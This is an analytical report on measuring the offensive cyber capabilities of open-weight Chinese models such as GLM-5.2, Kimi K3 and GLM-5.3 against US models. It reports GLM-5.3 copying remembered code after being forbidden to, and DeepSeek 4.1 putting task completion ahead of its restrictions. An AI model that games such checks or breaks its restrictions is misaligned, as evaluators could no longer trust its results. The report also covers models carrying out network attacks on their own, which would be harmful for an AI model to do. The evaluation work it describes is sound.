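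The other explanation is that a long attack needs abilities that narrow tasks barely test. The model has to keep track of what it has found, decide what to try next and abandon an approach that isn't working. Irregular favours this explanation and considers sustained execution GLM-5.2's main weakness. Both explanations could be true.

The calculation with 95 and 90 percent assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, and that a failure is final. Real attacks differ in all three respects. An agent can often recover from a failed command. Failures can also be linked, as when a model misunderstands the network early on and wastes the rest of the run on the wrong machine.

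Differences in difficulty matter even more, because one hard step can block everything after it, and an average over separate tasks can hide a model's weakness at that step. Suppose two models complete 31 of the steps 99 percent of the time, but one completes the remaining step 80 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If an evaluator tested each step separately, the models would average 98 and 96 percent, but they would finish the full attack in 59 and 7 percent of runs.

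GLM-5.2's results look more like the effect of a hard step than of random failures. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If failures were random, they would be spread along the whole chain, and Opus 4.6 would have finished about one run in five. But no model had finished the attack before Mythos Preview did in April. With only ten runs per model, this evidence is suggestive at best.

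The kind of failure matters in practice because open-weight models are cheap to run again. AISI estimates that a full run on the range cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A user could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help if the failures were random but not if the same step blocked every run.

### How much weight the range can bear

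AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges. It had only two in May. It says the July results were broadly consistent across its other ranges, but it published the models' progress only for The Last Ones.

The 32 steps aren't 32 separate measurements either. If a model never gets past step 11, the test doesn't measure its ability at the remaining 21 steps, some of which might be easy for it. Opus 4.6's lead of about five steps could come from a single obstacle. Ten runs show how reliably a model gets past that obstacle, but not how it would do on a network with different obstacles.

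AISI also acknowledges that it can't tell why a model stalled from how far the model got. The model may have lacked the technical skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to keep planning and acting over such a long attack. An evaluator could separate these explanations by starting new runs at the step where the model stalled and supplying the information it needed from earlier steps. If the model then succeeded, it had the technical skill.

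The distinction affects which lag an official should use. A person working with a model can keep the notes, choose the next target and restart the model when it gets stuck. The four-month lag on narrow tasks is the better guide to that kind of attack, provided the model has the required skills. The longer lag on the range is more relevant to attacks a model carries out alone. Defenders who plan around only the longer lag may underestimate what a skilled attacker can already do with GLM-5.2's help.

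### Whether the tests brought out the models' best

AISI says it probably slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to adapt its set-up to them. Better elicitation would shorten the measured lag if it helped GLM-5.2 more than the closed models.

Some users think the underestimate is more than slight. They say that AISI's tests do badly at bringing out the abilities of unusual models, and that GLM-5.2 is better than Opus 4.6 at security research. They also say that GLM-5.2 deteriorates quickly in long sessions. That would help explain why it stalled on the range, but it would also be a weakness for anyone who wants the model to work alone.

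Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, offers some evidence for the complaint. He tested GLM-5.1, the previous version, on ten private scenarios in which a model had to rediscover and exploit security flaws that he and his colleagues had found. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 but worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The flaws weren't public, so the model could hardly have memorised them. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and finding and exploiting one flaw is closer to AISI's narrow tasks than to a 32-step attack. The result suggests that the lag on single problems may be even shorter than four months, but it doesn't contradict the longer lag on the range.

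Prompts can make a large difference to a model's score. With Z.ai's own mathematics prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on OTIS-AIME in CAISI's tests, ahead of Opus 4.8 and V4 Pro, which both scored 97.1. The prompt raised GLM-5.2's score by 5 to 10 percent, so without it the model would have scored at most about 94 percent and come last among the five tested. AISI hasn't reported looking for similar gains on its cyber tasks, so nobody knows whether a different prompt would raise scores there.

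The effect of the scaffold varies from test to test. A results listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives GLM-5.2 81.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with one scaffold and 82.7 with another. In Semgrep's test, according to eWeek, the company's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61 percent, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Semgrep's system may also have used a different model, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. But that gap of 14 to 22 points is far larger than the two points between GLM-5.2 and the better Claude Code set-up.

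Refusals may also cause undercounting. V4 Pro occasionally refused narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

### What token limits hide

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time the task takes a person. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour needs millions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures can look like a lack of ability. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

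AISI deliberately keeps the limit on narrow tasks low, at 2.5 million tokens, so that new results are comparable with old ones and because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for the suite to measure them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. In AISI's later tests, the larger budget raised one recent model's time horizon at 80 percent success from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

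A low token limit can badly understate ability without changing the lag, as long as it lowers the scores of the models being compared about equally. AISI checked this by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using all 96 narrow tasks, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. The low limit is therefore unlikely to explain the four- and five-month lags. The success rates themselves are weak evidence that either model is below some threshold, because someone with more money could buy more or longer attempts.

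There is no such check for the range, where 100 million tokens is a tighter limit than it sounds. McFadyen and colleagues explain that AISI's token budgets include everything a model reads, and an agent normally rereads its record of the session before every action. If that record averages 100,000 tokens, the budget allows about 1,000 actions, or roughly 30 for each of the 32 steps. CAISI counts repeated reading at only 2 percent, so the same rereading would count as 2 million tokens. A model that writes out long reasoning reaches AISI's limit after fewer actions if that reasoning stays in the record.

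McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five American models were still making progress on the range at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high level, and Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low one, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. AISI described GLM-5.2 as stalling, which suggests that it was more like Sonnet 4.5. If so, more tokens alone would not have helped it much.

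Better handling of the session record might have helped more. In AISI's long runs, the software replaces older parts of the record with a summary written by the model, which can omit a detail needed many steps later. In the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, this happened once the record passed 130,000 tokens. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 to work with up to a million tokens. If AISI used a similar threshold in July, GLM-5.2 could use only a small part of that capacity, though the users who say it gets worse in long sessions would not expect a longer record to help.

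Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can change the set-up or train the model further for this kind of work, so its failure on the range is only weak evidence that a determined user couldn't get it to complete the attack.

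## Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the question of a crossed threshold

On 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2 appeared, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model. A day later, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was first on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building web pages. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

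None of the 35 tested cyber capability. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published preliminary results on 23 July that put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table adds the US models' ExploitBench score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
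| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs on The Last Ones | none | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

According to TechInformed, the ExploitBench score covers 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to the most severe outcome, making the target run any code the attacker chooses. A score of 32 percent means showing about five of the 16 capabilities on an average task, and 76 percent means about twelve. K3 made partial progress on many of the flaws but never took full control.

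The evaluators switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user can get from them, because the public versions of the US models have their safeguards on.

### Average, best run and reliability

In one of its ten runs, K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which GLM-5.2 had stalled. Whether K3 "can" carry out this attack unaided depends on how one turns ten runs into a single answer. AISI's earlier results for US models on the same range make the difference visible:

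| Standard | Kimi K3 | First US model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 17 | Opus 4.6, with 16 (February) | about 5 months |
| Best run | complete | Mythos Preview (April) | about 3 months |
| Completes at least half its runs | no | a newer Mythos Preview, with 6 of 10 (May) | not yet reached |

The average is the best of these measures for ranking models because it uses all ten runs, but it doesn't show how uneven they were. If the complete run counts as 32 steps, the other nine averaged just over 15, slightly below the average for Opus 4.6, which never finished the attack.

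A defender should care more about K3's best run, because an attacker can try again, while a company selling automated security testing would need the reliability that K3 lacks. Whether the same ten runs show that K3 "has reached the level" therefore depends on whether the official asking is concerned with attacks or with commercial testing.

The evaluators judged K3 by its best run. They concluded that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. One success establishes this for the network they tested. Their conclusion covers other networks too, but all ten runs took place on this one, which had no active defenders and contained an attack path that its designers had put there. One complete run on a different network would have supported the wider claim better than several more on the same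 one.

### The uncertainty in ten runs

Ten runs leave a wide range of possible success rates, usually expressed as a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. For one success in ten, the interval runs from about 0.3 percent to about 45 percent. A model with a true rate of 45 percent would complete at most one of the ten runs only about 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.3 percent would complete at least one about as rarely.

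| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3, whole attack) | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 of 10 (a leading US model, whole attack) | 26% to 88% |
| 7 of 10 (the best US model, whole attack) | 35% to 93% |
| 0 of 41 (Kimi K3, most severe ExploitBench outcome) | 0% to 9% |

K3 fails the standard of completing at least half its runs, since the upper end of its interval is below 50 percent. If the standard were one run in five, ten runs would be too few to tell whether K3 met it. Ten successes in a hundred runs would narrow the interval to between 5 and 18 percent, which would show that K3 fell short.

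K3 is probably less reliable than the best US models, even though their intervals overlap. If K3 were as reliable as the model with seven complete runs, a difference at least as large as the observed one would turn up about 2 percent of the time. For the model with six, the figure is 6 percent. K3's record is compatible with that of GPT-5.5, though. In AISI's first tests in the spring, GPT-5.5 completed two runs in ten and Mythos Preview three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 later completed three in ten.

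If the runs are independent, an attacker using K3 who wants a 90 percent chance of at least one success needs four runs if the true success rate is at the upper end of the interval (45 percent), 22 if it is 10 percent, and about 900 if it is at the lower end.

K3's zero on ExploitBench shows that it clearly didn't match the leading models in July. Those models reached the most severe outcome on about half the tasks, and a model as capable as they were would almost never fail all 41. The zero doesn't show whether K3 could produce an attack that severe given enough attempts, because a model with a 5 percent chance of success on each task would still have a 12 percent chance of failing all 41.

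### A rating from one benchmark

UK AISI / CAISI also gave K3 an overall cyber rating, again based on IRT, and plotted it beside those of other Chinese and US models. They based K3's rating on ExploitBench alone, while every other model's rating covered more tasks and more areas of security. They ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, whose weights were not yet public.

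The chart's wider error bar for K3 accounts for the small number of tasks but not for the choice of skill. All 41 tasks concern flaws in one component of the Chrome browser, and a model may be much better or worse at breaking codes or moving through a network. GLM-5.3, the next Chinese model, shows how uneven these skills can be. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that it scored 23.8 percent on the same kind of web-application flaw that Semgrep used to test its predecessor, GLM-5.2. That was level with Opus 4.8 but below GLM-5.2's 26.8 percent. Someone who rated GLM-5.3 on this test alone would conclude that Z.ai had made no progress.

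Semgrep warns that scores on this task vary from run to run and says it is repeating the test. GLM-5.2 had scored 39 percent in Semgrep's June test, so a change of run or set-up moved its score by 12 points, four times the gap between the two GLM models.

K3 also placed between GLM-5.2 and the leaders on the cyber range, which gives some independent support to its rating. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on multi-stage challenges, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved, and recovered better from failed approaches. On FrontierCyber, a harder set, K3 made progress but produced no verified solution. The results of three tests with different tasks therefore agree on K3's place in the order, which is stronger evidence than a narrower error bar on any one of them would be.

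### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's comparison

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training of a base model for particular kinds of work. It also says that cyber capability developed faster than the company had expected.

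Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent in the British and American test a few weeks earlier. A government that had judged GLM-5.2 to be below some threshold in July would have been right about that model, but within two months Z.ai had more than doubled the score without building a new base model.

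Baptista and Chen also report a timed test on which GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3's total fell from 58 to 53 percent of Mythos 5's with the extra time, so the two models looked slightly closer on the shorter test.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April because it could build complete attacks on its own. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks drawn at random from Anthropic's internal Binary Exploitation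 benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Neither did Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

The ExploitBench result rests on 410 attempts per model, which would be ten at each of the benchmark's 41 tasks. GLM-5.3's rate is 12.2 percent and Mythos Preview's is 13.7 percent. The gap of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 2.3 points, which is if anything too small because it treats the attempts as independent. The result is therefore compatible with equal rates, a lead of several points for Mythos Preview, or a small lead for GLM-5.3.

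The percentages from the internal benchmark are harder to interpret. Willison (2026), in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, quotes a passage from Anthropic's post that gives the number of tasks and the share of trials that succeeded, but not the number of trials per task. Kumari describes the result as success on 4 percent of the tasks, which is equivalent only if each model tried each task once. In that case, one model succeeded on four tasks and the other on six, with intervals of 1 to 10 percent and 2 to 13 percent, and the result does not distinguish the two models.

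With ten trials per task, as on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would have 40 successes in 1,000 trials and Mythos Preview would have 60. That difference would be about twice its standard error if the trials were independent, but they aren't. All 40 of GLM-5.3's successes could have come from four tasks that it solved every time, while Mythos Preview might have solved 20 different tasks some of the time. In that case, the two percentages wouldn't show that Mythos Preview had much broader skill.

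### What rare successes prove

Anthropic's post says that "a meaningful threshold has clearly been crossed" because earlier models never succeed. With one trial per task, comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 alone would not make this clear. If the two models were equally capable, GLM-5.3 would get all four successes about 6 percent of the time. Including Opus 4.6 lowers that figure to 1.2 percent, and chance is an even less likely explanation given that K3 and DeepSeek's model also had no successes.

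The comparison is unnecessary if the threshold is that a model can do the task without help. Four successes are then enough if they are genuine, however rare they are. Anthropic's data only partly support a claim of parity with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was close on both benchmarks, but both test the same broad skill, turning a software flaw into a working attack.

A model that matches Mythos Preview, which dates from April, is also still behind the frontier. In July, the leading US models reached ExploitBench's most severe outcome on 49 percent of tasks in the British and American test. If Anthropic counted the same outcome, both GLM-5.3's 12 percent and Mythos Preview's 14 percent are far below that, though different set-ups may explain part of the gap. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put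 it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Mythos Preview predates GLM-5.3 by almost exactly four months, so "as good as Mythos" and "four months behind" describe the same result.

Crossing this threshold doesn't mean serious harm will follow. Epoch AI reports an argument that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The argument is weaker for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai can't cut off someone who runs a downloaded copy.

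### Whether the successes are genuine

The software flaws used in ExploitBench are public, and some date from 2024, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of them. An attack learned from training data still works against an unpatched browser, and defenders have to take it seriously. But it is poor evidence that the model could attack software that wasn't in its training data.

Anthropic's other tests partly address this objection. The internal benchmark is unpublished. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, and that in one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working attack. If the flaws were new, the model can't have memorised them. But people took part in that work, so it is better evidence of what a skilled researcher can do with GLM-5.3 than of what the model can do alone.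 The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from two known flaws. The work cost $20.40 and took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3, published in October, show how much memory can contribute. In one test, the model had to find flaws in open-source code. Code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular had not forbidden this. In another test Irregular did forbid it, but GLM-5.3 still repeatedly copied remembered code word for word. A scoring program that checks only the answer would have counted those runs as successes, so evaluators need to read the transcripts behind a handful of successes, just as they need to for SWE-bench results.

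### A competitor as evaluator

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing and has been asking for regulation. A finding that a free Chinese model is dangerous serves all of these interests. Anthropic also chose which tests to run, and outsiders cannot inspect its internal benchmark.

Anthropic has conflicting interests, though. It also had to report that a model anyone can download comes close to one it considered too dangerous to sell freely. If it had wanted to make its own product look better, it could have compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 and shown a large gap.

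The better reason to believe the ExploitBench comparison is that sources with opposite interests agree. Z.ai claimed 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview in July. The set-ups differed, but Anthropic also found a small deficit. Z.ai would have wanted its model to look strong to customers, and Anthropic may have wanted it to look threatening. CAISI, which has its own stake in American leadership, put GLM-5.3 four months behind.

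No such cross-check exists for the internal benchmark. When Anthropic earlier ran its Claude models on ExploitBench, it gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them. It could do the same here by giving AISI or CAISI the 100 tasks, the transcripts of the successful trials, and the number of attempts. Until someone outside Anthropic has seen them, the 4 percent result is useful support for the ExploitBench result but too weak to show on its own that a model has crossed a threshold.

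### Assessments since October

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Two leading closed models had completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve in separate assessments. Irregular published its report in late October, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers both the attack results and the findings on broken instructions.

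The intervals are 5 to 54 percent for GLM-5.3, 56 to nearly 100 percent for nine of ten, and 74 to 100 percent for twelve of twelve. The gap is therefore too large to be due to chance, although The Straits Times points out that the tests were not identical. Counting scenarios completed "at least once" again judges a model by its best run, and each extra attempt makes that standard easier to meet. A model that completes a scenario in 10 percent of its runs has a 65 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten runs. These counts can only be compared if each model had the same number of attempts.

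Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its online service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Its predecessor also ranked near the top of that index in the same week that it failed to reach the most severe outcome on any ExploitBench task. K3.1 Pro's score is therefore not evidence that its cyber capability is either strong or weak, and an official who needs to know would have to test for it.

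Chinese evaluators have also begun to publish. In the autumn, the safety company Fangcun AI assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun found large safety improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, with performance near or equal to leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun also found cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of its restrictions, much as Irregular had with GLM-5.3. Global Times is a state newspaper and Fangcun sells safety services, but a Chinese evaluator has no obvious reason to invent this weakness. The finding concerns the model's behavior, so it doesn't directly show how large the lag is.

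Outside tests matter more because Chinese developers publish few of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could find a safety result tied to the specific model for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers.

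### Whether distillation explains the pattern

A popular explanation for K3's strong general scores and weak attack results is that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable, that is, trained K3 on Fable's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of this in July, and The Decoder connects the accusation to the cyber results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but very few exploits. A model trained on them could match Fable on standard benchmarks without learning to carry out advanced attacks.

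If that is right, distillation lifts scores on well-known benchmarks more than it lifts broader ability, and any lag calculated from those benchmarks is too short. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls K3's scores exceptionally strong in *Import AI 465* but finds some brittleness in the model (Clark, 2026). The blogger scaling01 adds that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power, and that this remains true after correcting for the index's upper limit. scaling01 suggests distillation as one cause but thinks the timing is weak evidence for it. Other possible causes are that following is easier than leading, or that Chinese developers trained hard for the skills the index measures.

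Several facts fit the explanation badly. According to scaling01, K3 was also behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems, and Anthropic's cyber filters can't account for a weakness in mathematics. DeepSeek's models were already weakest at cyber and software tasks in 2025, long before Fable existed. Fable 5 also came out only 37 days before K3, and a US directive cut off access to it for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but K3's base model must have come from somewhere else. This limit would not apply to answers from earlier Claude models.

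GLM-5.3 is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Its cyber scores more than doubled through post-training, in a field where a closed model's answers should be hardest to collect. Distillation can be part of post-training, so Z.ai's statement doesn't rule it out. But if the filters work as The Decoder supposes, Z.ai must have got most of this skill by other means. K3's weakness may then mean only that Moonshot hadn't trained it for exploits. Moonshot chose 35 benchmarks, none of them about security, which suggests that cyber was not a priority.

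Distillation can also pass on broad ability. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model that Anthropic distilled from Mythos Preview, and estimates their scores on Epoch AI's capability index at 160 and 161. If the guess is correct, Fable 5 kept almost all of the larger model's ability. But Anthropic would have had full access to Mythos Preview, while a foreign developer can use only the answers it collects through a public service. GLM-5.1 also beat Opus 4.6 on Lebovic's private security scenarios. If GLM-5.1 was distilled, this is another sign that distilled models can have skills beyond those the popular benchmarks test.

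Researchers could test the claim by training one copy of an open base model on a stronger model's answers and another on solutions from people or from the base model itself, stopping when the two copies scored the same on public benchmarks. Then they would give both copies unpublished tasks in other fields. If the distilled copy did worse on those tasks, its benchmark scores would have risen more than its broader ability. Researchers could also compare fields where the stronger model answers freely with fields where it refuses. If The Decoder's explanation is right, the distilled copy would do worse mainly in fields where the stronger model refuses, whereas ordinary training for the test would leave it worse at every kind of task that the public benchmarks omit.

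Epoch AI's impression that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Moonshot's training records would be the most useful evidence for K3. Without them, an evaluator can measure where the model is weak but won't necessarily know whether distillation is the reason.

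## What US guidance and EU law ask of benchmark evidence

The AI Action Plan, which led CAISI to test DeepSeek in 2025, gave the agency subjects to evaluate but set no standard of evidence. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes the plan as a mandate for the federal government to evaluate foreign AI systems and their security risks. Voluntary guidance on how to run and report such tests followed in 2026. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding and makes benchmark results one of the grounds for putting a model under its strictest rules.

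### Guidance for evaluators

CAISI released a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft in July, when an international guide cited the January version.

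That guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The Network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China, and it wrote the guide for evaluators outside the developer. The tests of Chinese models followed some of its advice better than the rest:

| Subject | The Network's advice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
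| Thing measured | Define it in advance and state what the test leaves out | CAISI fixed its suite for V4 Pro beforehand, but Kimi K3's cyber rating came from one benchmark |
| Settings | Record the host, reasoning effort and safeguards | The evaluators of K3 disclosed that the US models' safeguards were off |
| Faulty hosting | Compare results with the developer's scores | CAISI reproduced one of V4 Pro's published scores |
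| Uncertainty | Repeat each item and report intervals | AISI gave each model ten runs on its cyber range |
| Contamination | Keep questions or answers private | CAISI keeps PortBench unpublished |
| Cheating | Read transcripts and cut off the internet where possible | CAISI found online answers in GPT-5's Cybench runs |

The Network also says that evaluators should always score all models the same way. They should use the same prompts and settings to compare models under equal conditions, but adapt them to a model to find out what it is capable of. A government that wants to know both how far a model lags behind others and whether it reaches a capability threshold may therefore need two sets of runs.

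Adapting the set-up can inflate a model's score, a problem the guide only partly addresses. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability, because some prompts score well by chance. The Network therefore advises evaluators to tune on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and report results only on the remaining 20 to 30 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions and raise the standard error of GPT-5's score from 2.4 points to between 4.4 and 5.3. On Cybench, it would leave 8 to 12 tasks. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. For short benchmarks, it would be better to tune on a different set of similar questions. CAISI avoided the problem with GLM-5.2 by using a mathematics prompt from Z.ai, although Z.ai may have tuned that prompt on the same public exams.

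The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and of agents, though the Network thinks many of its practices apply to agents too. The evidence that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could carry out attacks came from tests of agents, so the guide helps least with the hardest judgements about these models.

### Two meanings of accuracy

NIST's work on statistics is further along. In February it issued AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), as a finished report. It sets out how evaluators should calculate uncertainty.

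NIST's *New Report* distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain, even when the two estimates are nearly the same.

Suppose a test has *n* questions and the model answers each one *k* times. Let *B* be the variance of its chance of success from question to question, and *W* its average variance on a single question. The standard errors are then

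benchmark accuracy: √(*W*/(*nk*))

generalized accuracy: √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*))

For example, on a 200-question test, a model might solve 80 percent of the questions every time, 10 percent half the time, and 10 percent never. Its score is 85 percent, *B* is 0.1025, and *W* is 0.025.

| | Standard error with one run | With ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 2.5 points | 2.3 points |

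After ten runs, a two-point lead over a similar model would be about four standard errors of the difference for benchmark accuracy, but less than one for generalized accuracy (if the two results are independent). A developer could therefore truthfully call the lead statistically significant even though an official could be right to ignore it. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they mean. A claim about a foreign model's ability needs at least generalized accuracy, which still covers only questions like those in the test.

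Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to the IRT formula that CAISI uses. This method estimates each AI model's capability and treats question difficulties as random draws from a distribution. It gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. In a trial with 22 AI models, the difficulty labels assigned by GPQA-Diamond's question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This is a reason to be cautious about any scale that grades tasks by the expertise a person would need, as AISI's cyber suite does.

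The method also distinguishes uneven ability from inconsistency. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on two sets of reasoning puzzles, but their answers to the same question varied more on one set than on the other. The difference determines how much an attacker would gain from repeated attempts.

### Secret tests and unclear targets

The US government doesn't always disclose as much as NIST recommends. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models on 3 August but did not release the document or the testing metrics. Keeping test questions secret guards against contamination, but outsiders can't tell what a result measures if the metrics are secret too.

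NIST has begun to build more held-out tests through a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme starts with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it won't immediately help with disputed coding or cyber scores.

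Scale AI has also produced a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 percent correctly. Scale AI's researchers say they wanted to study uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could already do. But testing a model's answers doesn't measure uplift directly, which requires comparing people who use the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. A model that answers many questions correctly might still give little help to a novice who can't carry out the laboratory work.

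NIST seems to think uplift needs its own guidance. On 24 November it published another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" stands for super intelligence. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

### How the AI Act classifies a model

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and DeepSeek are both foreign companies under the Act. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties, including testing and incident reporting. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

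The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was trained on about 33 trillion tokens, so it would exceed the threshold if it used more than about 50 billion parameters per token (10²⁵/(6 × 33 × 10¹²)). V4 Pro uses only a fraction of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Anyone with the weights can work out how many it uses, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens. Later stages of training add to the number of operations.

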